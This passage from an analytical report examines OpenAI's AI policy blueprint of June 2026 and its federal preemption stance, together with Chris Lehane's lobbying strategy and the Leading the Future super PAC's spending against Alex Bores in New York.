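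Trump then acted without Congress. He promised a "ONE RULE" order and signed it on 11 December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and the commerce secretary to list the most burdensome ones. It also put some states' federal broadband money at risk and called for draft legislation to create a national framework.

Just before the signing, an article in the National Law Review argued that OpenAI might already have undermined the order's legal basis with its footnote about Congress. That gives the footnote too much weight, because a company's opinion does not bind courts. OpenAI's reading of the law was sound, though, and the order did not by itself cancel any state law. OpenAI wrote the footnote nine months earlier, so it does not show what the company thought of the order. Neither OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint nor Lehane's article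 on state and federal law that July mentions the order. Both treat the frontier safety measures of California, New York and Illinois as a foundation, while Trump's order treated state AI laws mainly as an obstacle.

### The blueprint of 2 June 2026

OpenAI's new proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), is dated the day Trump signed his order on early government access to powerful AI models. In it, OpenAI called for "more than voluntary commitments" and set out a plan it named reverse federalism, in which large states pass matching laws and Congress then adopts them as the national standard. The templates were California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

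Under the plan, frontier developers would have to evaluate their models for severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, loss of human control, and progress towards AI that speeds up its own development. They would also have to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents, protect unreleased models from theft and not punish whistleblowers. Large developers would pay an independent auditor to check their compliance each year.

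CAISI would become a permanent institution with its own funding, hiring powers and access to classified computers. Once it had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not "approve or block deployments". A developer could release a model against CAISI's advice if it published the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty. The one firm barrier would be in government purchasing, since federal agencies could not use frontier systems without a recognised safety evaluation.

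OpenAI's position had changed considerably since its 2025 submission. Testing would be compulsory, as would much of what companies had been doing voluntarily. In 2025 Lehane had asked for liability protection as a reward for taking part. Now the company wrote that the law "should not provide blanket safe harbors from responsibility" for severe harms, though "blanket" leaves room for narrower protections. Preemption would come with "this comprehensive federal framework in place" and would cover only state laws on the same frontier risks. States would keep their powers over the protection of young people, electricity, the environment and AI education, which answers most of Nguyen's earlier objection.

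### Altman's visit to Congress and the dispute over the NSA

Altman spent that week in Washington arguing for the plan. He met Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, who told CNBC that they had discussed a "light touch" framework. According to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*, Altman urged lawmakers to reject any requirement for federal approval before release, and to give the Commerce Department more money for testing and more scientists who understood cybersecurity and biological weapons. OpenAI opposed mandatory approval but wanted Congress to make testing mandatory once CAISI was ready, so The Next Web was only partly right to present this as an effort to keep government review voluntary.

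He also praised Trump's order, writing on X that it "gets the balance right". But OpenAI disagreed with the White House about who should lead the testing. The order chose the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, while OpenAI wanted CAISI, a civilian body. Lehane told Politico that CAISI already had the "sophisticated testing" needed and a close relationship with both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). He also worried that companies could not tell how capable a model had to be before the NSA would examine it.

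Ball, who had been so puzzled by the 2025 submission, now called OpenAI's position reasonable. He argued that having a civilian agency test mostly in the open was the way to keep evaluation from becoming a licensing regime, whereas a classified process could drift into one. His approval carries somewhat less weight because two weeks later Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported that he would lead a new team at OpenAI working on frontier AI policy. But he had helped write the Action Plan after the 2025 submission, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026) notes, so he was not simply a convert to OpenAI's cause. His warning also held up well, since within weeks OpenAI was holding back GPT-5.6 at the government's request, under a process with no published rules.

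### Evaluation without a veto

OpenAI gave only brief reasons for denying CAISI a veto. It wanted to protect "iterative deployment", its practice of releasing models in steps and learning from how people use them, which a slow approval process would interrupt. It thought a new agency should take on duties gradually. It also wanted several sources of expertise "rather than a single institutional gatekeeper". In July, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) added that defenders of power grids and other vital systems need the best models before attackers get comparable tools.

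These are reasons for a fast and competent regulator, but they apply less strongly to a veto that the regulator would use only when a test showed a grave danger. The blueprint is also inconsistent. OpenAI wrote that no single company should decide the pace of AI innovation, but it left each company to decide when to release its own models. OpenAI could reply that Congress would set the overall pace using what CAISI learned, but Congress would have to pass another law to stop a particular model.

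In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviewed each provision of the blueprint and concluded that its "mandatory" evaluation is close to advisory. Khan argued that publicity and the threat of lawsuits might discipline a developer in most cases, but that neither can undo a catastrophe. Khan was most critical of the deadline rule, because it makes the check weakest when CAISI is busiest. A draft House bill implied a budget of about $100 million a year, and CAISI would have to compete with AI companies' salaries for staff. Khan suggested giving the agency a limited extension when it runs late. Khan granted that keeping "a single government censor" away from releases has value, but considered the loss of any hard stop a real drawback for safety.

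Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, was less troubled by the missing veto. He expected the government to step in if a test revealed something alarming enough, whether or not a law required it to, and he expected the main laboratories to act accordingly. The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic's models later that month supported his first prediction. It also showed the drawback of relying on improvised powers, since Anthropic had no settled procedure to follow.

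Both critics worried more about preemption. Khan warned that Congress could override state laws quickly but would need years to develop evaluation methods and train auditors, leaving a period with neither state laws nor federal testing. SB 53 was already in force and carried penalties. OpenAI's wording takes this danger into account but doesn't remove it, because a framework could be "in place" on paper long before CAISI could test anything. Khan acknowledged that Congress could avoid most of the gap by copying the states' disclosure and reporting duties into federal law from the first day. The new federal testing would still come later.

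Mowshowitz found the blueprint far better than he had expected and said he would seriously consider a deal along its lines. His doubts were about what would become of it:

- Fines in the millions would mean little to companies of this size, so the law would need some way to force them to comply.
- The administration might not enforce the law, or might enforce it selectively.
- Congress would probably dilute state laws that were already compromises.
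- If Congress preempted everything to do with frontier risk and then never acted again, states would be unable to respond to new dangers.

Lehane's July article made preemption seem less urgent. He wrote that, until Congress acted, states could create a "de facto national standard" by passing laws that mirrored one another, and that California, New York and Illinois had begun to do so. The more they succeed, the fewer conflicting state laws Congress would need to override. Lehane still thought a federal law essential, and called the draft House bill, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, "a productive step forward". By August, Fortune reported, more than 250 state lawmakers had opposed overriding state laws before meaningful federal protections were in place, while the White House and some of its allies in Congress were still looking for ways to block some state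 laws.

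## Chris Lehane's political strategy

Chris Lehane, who signed OpenAI's March 2025 submission and coined the term "reverse federalism", built his career among Democrats. In Bill Clinton's White House, he worked to discredit the president's investigators during the Monica Lewinsky scandal. He also came up with the phrase "vast right-wing conspiracy", according to Lapowsky's *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*. He later helped Airbnb fight local housing rules, then set up Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used to help defeat unfriendly candidates in the 2024 elections.

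Lehane advised Altman as a consultant when OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman in November 2023. He joined the company in early 2024 and became its head of global policy that August. He replaced Anna Makanju, a former Obama administration official who had led OpenAI's outreach to policymakers after ChatGPT and sat behind Altman at the May 2023 hearing. A former employee told Lapowsky that OpenAI moved Makanju to a lesser role against her will, and OpenAI declined to comment. The company therefore chose a more combative policy chief before Trump won the election. But if OpenAI is right that it opposed SB 1047 before Lehane took over, he did not start its resistance to regulation.

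Lehane has been open about his method. *Masters of Disaster*, a 2012 book on damage control that he co-wrote, includes the commandment "Respond with Overwhelming Force". In a talk at Amherst College, he said that anyone facing opposition should reveal who is behind it and what they stand to gain. He wanted critics to "pay some type of price", even if only exposure. When his interviewer suggested that this meant fighting back and making it hurt, Lehane agreed. Exposing the people behind a campaign is often fair, since voters benefit from knowing who pays for it. OpenAI's critics have done the same to a super PAC that Lehane helped plan.

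### Leading the Future and the campaign against Alex Bores

Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were the main backers of Leading the Future, a super PAC that launched in August 2025 with a promised $100 million. It planned to support AI-friendly candidates in both parties and oppose politicians it saw as holding the industry back. Fortune (2025) reported that it would follow Sacks's approach to regulation. The founders modelled the super PAC on Fairshake. Leading the Future spends much of its money through two other super PACs, Think Big for Democratic races and American Mission for Republican ones. An allied advocacy group, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors.

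Press reports say that the network raised $75 million, $100 million or $125 million. The election filings support the lowest figure. Leading the Future reported raising $50.3 million in 2025, according to NOTUS. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists another $25.2 million for the first three months of 2026, nearly all of it from Andreessen Horowitz. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that total receipts had barely grown by the end of June, to $75.8 million. The higher figures may include pledges or money for Build American AI. Andreessen Horowitz's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, account for $50 million of the disclosed money, and Brockman and his wife for $25 million, a third of the total.

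Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who was running for Congress in Manhattan. Bores was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, which requires large AI companies to report on their safeguards against catastrophic risks. Fortune (2026) reported that the group opposed his original bill but accepted the weaker version that became law. The group continued to oppose Bores.

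One of its ads attacked Bores over his former job at the data company Palantir, accusing him of "enabling ICE and powering their deportations". Bores said he had left Palantir because of its contract with ICE, the federal immigration agency, and he sent Think Big a cease-and-desist letter. City & State (2026) reported that Think Big had put $326,000 into a new ad by January 2026. Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale is a donor to Leading the Future, so the group is unlikely to have objected to Palantir's work.

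Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) lists about $6.5 million in spending against Bores by 9 June. The final figure was $8.16 million, according to Transformer's *Think Big*, a tracker linked to the filings. The network spent more on this race than on any other. But in early June, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* showed $5.5 million from super PACs supporting Bores and $4.2 million against him. Josh Vlasto, who co-leads Leading the Future, accused Anthropic, its investors and groups it funds of trying to buy Bores a seat. Anthropic employees had given Bores $186,000, and OpenAI employees $57,500.

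Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June to Micah Lasher. The victory was awkward for the industry because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) pointed out. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode, said the attacks had backfired, because Bores was polling in single digits before they began and came within a few thousand votes of winning. The millions spent supporting Bores could also explain his rise.

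Bores thought the group had attacked him so early and publicly to frighten other lawmakers. If so, the results were mixed. The attacks helped keep a prominent AI legislator out of Congress, but in Utah the Republican Doug Fiefia won his state Senate race the same day after months of criticising AI money in politics. Fiefia had also resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill.

### OpenAI's distance from the group

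Three weeks before the New York primary, OpenAI tried to separate itself from Leading the Future (LTF). In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), the company wrote that it had never given money to a super PAC, that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, and that it "does not direct the activities of LTF, or have visibility into their operations".

OpenAI did not mention Lehane's part in setting up Leading the Future. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that he was one of several people who advised on the group's creation, and that people in AI policy believe he chose Vlasto to help lead it. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when asked. OpenAI said that the founders had consulted Lehane at the start but that he "has no current involvement". Lapowsky had earlier cited a report in The Information that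 Lehane "provides informal advice". These accounts could both be true if he stopped advising the group in the meantime.

Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, told Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of his four funders, and later that "the corporate funders all have a say". The super PAC Leading the Future replied that no part of its network had ever received money from OpenAI. OpenAI added that neither it nor the Brockmans had given to Build American AI. The super PAC's disclosed donors include the Brockmans but not OpenAI, so Leamer may have thought of Brockman's money as the company's. Outsiders cannot check Build American AI's donors. OpenAI's statement may well be literally accurate, but it gave a misleading picture of a group that the company's policy chief had helped design and its president had helped fund.

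Some OpenAI staff objected to the connection. At a tense meeting in May, employees pressed Lehane to clarify it, and the public statement followed soon after. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, welcomed the statement and said he disliked much of what he had heard about the super PAC. Fearn writes that by mid-July seven current employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC created partly to counter Brockman's network. That is less than 1% of what the Brockmans gave to the other side.

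The network's conduct made OpenAI's position harder. The company's statement had condemned astroturfing, the practice of passing off a paid campaign as popular support. Days later, Build American AI admitted that an outside contractor had run several anonymous accounts on X. In May, the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog on political money, had already filed a complaint with the Federal Election Commission accusing Think Big and American Mission of paying suppliers through shell companies to hide how they spent their money (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026). If the allegation is right, the filings give reliable totals but do not show who ultimately received the money.

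### Pressure on critics

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it would restructure as a for-profit company, and several non-profit groups opposed the plan. Encode filed a brief against it in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI then served subpoenas on the leaders of several non-profits. A sheriff's deputy delivered one to Calvin's home. It demanded his communications with Musk, including any about SB 53, the California safety bill that Encode was supporting.

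Calvin accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate people promoting a law that would bind it. He denied that Musk funded Encode. Lapowsky notes that Encode has taken money from the Future of Life Institute, which Musk has previously funded. The institute has also funded the publisher of Transformer, where Lapowsky's article appeared. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief, called the subpoenas "a routine step in litigation", and the company said that its lawyers, not Lehane, were in charge of them.

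Kwon's explanation is plausible for part of the request, since Encode had chosen to take part in Musk's case and OpenAI had a reason to ask whether Musk was backing its opponents. The explanation is much less convincing for the part about SB 53, which had no obvious bearing on whether OpenAI could restructure. The request also resembles Lehane's advice at Amherst to look for a critic's hidden backer, but no public evidence shows that he was involved in the subpoenas.

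It is also unclear whether Lehane was involved in OpenAI's defense against a lawsuit by the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. The family blames ChatGPT for his death. OpenAI's lawyers asked for eulogies and guest lists from his memorial service. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, thought the requests resembled opposition research but said he had no evidence that Lehane was involved. OpenAI said he was not.

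In late 2025 Common Sense Media, a child-safety advocacy group, proposed a California ballot measure to regulate children's use of AI. OpenAI responded with a less extensive measure, which Common Sense called a "cynical attempt to protect the status quo". An OpenAI spokesperson told Lapowsky that Lehane had led the decision to file the competing measure, and that the reason was urgency about protecting children. Filing it gave OpenAI a say in the text of the joint proposal that the two organisations later agreed on. Other child-safety groups have criticised the joint proposal.

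### Reverse federalism in the state capitals

Lehane took a similar approach to state safety laws, trying to shape bills he did not expect to stop. By the spring of 2026 the industry had spent nearly a year unsuccessfully asking Congress to override state AI laws. He told Politico that California, New York and Illinois were going to regulate anyway, because they were "deep blue states that tend to be more regulatory-oriented". He could still influence the rules they passed and get them to copy one another. In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*, he said his model was the technology industry's campaign on data privacy, in which lobbyists won nearly identical laws in many states while Congress passed nothing.

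Privacy advocates regard those laws as gifts to the industry, mainly because people cannot sue over violations. Lehane said that OpenAI wanted relatively strong safety rules this time because a real role for government would give the public more confidence in AI.

Lehane concentrated on governors, who can veto a bill or demand changes after a legislature has passed it. He said that Newsom in California and Kathy Hochul in New York were especially aware that their states could lose AI business under a strict law. A spokesperson for Newsom denied that one company had engineered the governor's decisions.

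OpenAI and its critics disagree about what this lobbying did. Lehane wrote that the company had "worked to improve SB 53", California's 2025 law. Calvin, who had worked on the bill, said he laughed out loud when he read that, and that OpenAI had consistently tried to weaken the bill. In New York, Hochul rewrote the RAISE Act to closely resemble SB 53 before signing it in December 2025. Calvin said OpenAI had pressed her to do so, while Lehane praised her for harmonising the two laws. The New York outcome supports both accounts, because the rewrite made developers' duties more consistent across two large states by bringing the tougher bill closer to the milder law.

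OpenAI's lobbying in Illinois is harder to explain as a simple effort to weaken regulation. The company first supported a bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. After employees complained, it dropped that bill and endorsed SB 315, which added mandatory audits by outside experts to the disclosure and reporting duties in the California and New York laws. Calvin had expected OpenAI to push for a copy of those laws, with no audits. He told Politico he was pleasantly surprised, and that Illinois looked like "a deliberate reset" after lobbying that had been "extremely reactive and haphazard". His approval is significant because OpenAI had subpoenaed him the year before.

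It was still only partial approval, and the state laws are weak in places. Politico notes that they avoid large fines and create little new liability if a model causes a catastrophe. In July, Lehane listed the essential parts of the common standard as safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, but not penalties. He also warned that extra provisions could lead to "policy creep" and divert small companies' money from safety work. That is a reasonable argument against 50 different sets of forms, but not against higher fines, which cost nothing to a company that obeys the law.

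Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, noted an apparent contradiction in OpenAI courting the states while a super PAC funded by its president was paying to override their laws. The aims were less opposed than they look, because OpenAI also wanted Congress to override state frontier safety rules once a federal law could replace them. In 2025, by contrast, Leading the Future and Build American AI spent $10 million campaigning for preemption while the states' rules were still being developed.

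The network then moved towards OpenAI's position. Build American AI endorsed SB 315 shortly after OpenAI did, and Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act despite its campaign against Bores. Transformer notes that a different group backed by Andreessen Horowitz opposed both measures. The firm's founders had given Leading the Future twice as much as the Brockmans had, so based on donations alone, one would have expected the network to follow the firm. The endorsements are some evidence that OpenAI's views influence the network, although the network may also have decided that fighting popular safety laws was bad politics.

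### Whether OpenAI turned Republican

OpenAI kept ties to both parties even as Brockman gave to MAGA Inc. and Altman praised Trump. Lehane worked closely with the administration. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, notes that he was at the White House in March 2025 to discuss OpenAI's priorities, including preemption. He also kept up his ties with Democrats, among them his friend Newsom. Ann O'Leary, Newsom's former chief of staff, joined OpenAI as vice president of global policy. At Lehane's urging, the company also hired Aaron Chatterji, who had been chief economist at Biden's Commerce Department.

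*OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Curi, 2026) reported that OpenAI hired from both parties again in September 2026. Jessica Schumer, a former Obama administration official and the daughter of the Senate's Democratic leader, took charge of policy in the Northeast. Caulder Harvill-Childs, who had worked for the Republican speaker of Georgia's House, took the Southeast. OpenAI needs people like him to spread reverse federalism beyond Democratic states. Lehane suggested to Politico that AI safety laws in Republican states may focus more on children than the laws he has worked on in Democratic states. OpenAI has also endorsed the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill from Marsha Blackburn, who helped defeat the 2025 moratorium.

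Leading the Future's network leans further towards the Republicans. By December 2026 it had spent $18.8 million supporting Republican candidates and $10.6 million supporting Democrats, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. It had spent nothing against Republicans, and all $8.2 million of its attack money went against Bores. But a network that wanted only a Republican Congress would not have spent so much on Democrats, so its choices are better explained by candidates' positions on AI.

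Lehane was already planning for politics after Trump. He had published *Special Edition*, an essay advising candidates in the 2026 midterms on how to win as an "AI populist". Then he wrote a memo for people who might run for president in 2028. He sent it to about six of them, and to some members of Congress and other political figures, according to IT之家's *OpenAI喊话2028美大选候选人* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report. Politico published the memo on 2 November, the day before the midterms.

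Lehane predicts that AI will be the main issue of the 2028 election, and compares the moment to 1932, when Franklin Roosevelt won the presidency before creating the New Deal. He recommends a "third path" between people who want AI to advance "without speed limits" and those who would leave it to "a self-appointed elite". He says candidates should have answers on safety and human control, taxes, children and jobs, the cost of living, and competition with China. He cites polling in which 66% of voters want AI development to continue, including 53% who want stronger safeguards, while 24% prefer a pause.

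Lehane's sharpest warning is for Democrats. If their candidates promise a moratorium on data centres, he writes, America could soon lose its lead to China for lack of computing power. He says such a promise "could well be the 2028 version" of the 2002 vote for war in Iraq, which later hurt many Democrats who had supported it. *OpenAI’s policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports his claim that OpenAI's analysts found likely Chinese influence operations that blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. Such operations, if real, would not show that residents are wrong about their bills. OpenAI also has an interest in opposing a moratorium, which would threaten its own building plans.

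Democrats won a sweeping victory the day after the memo came out. VandeHei and Allen (2026) had already predicted in *Behind the Curtain* that AI companies would face "a harsher Washington" after the vote. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, which criticises the power of large technology companies, saw the memo as a marked change from OpenAI's 2025 agenda of faster development and fewer regulatory barriers. She objected to the comparison with Roosevelt because the New Deal used state power for the public's benefit, whereas a private company wrote this memo to promote policies that would benefit it. *OpenAI вже намагається вплинути на вибори 2028 року в США* (Сизов, 2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that the New Deal limited corporate power, and that it is less clear how Lehane's version would hold AI companies responsible for the economic disruption they cause.
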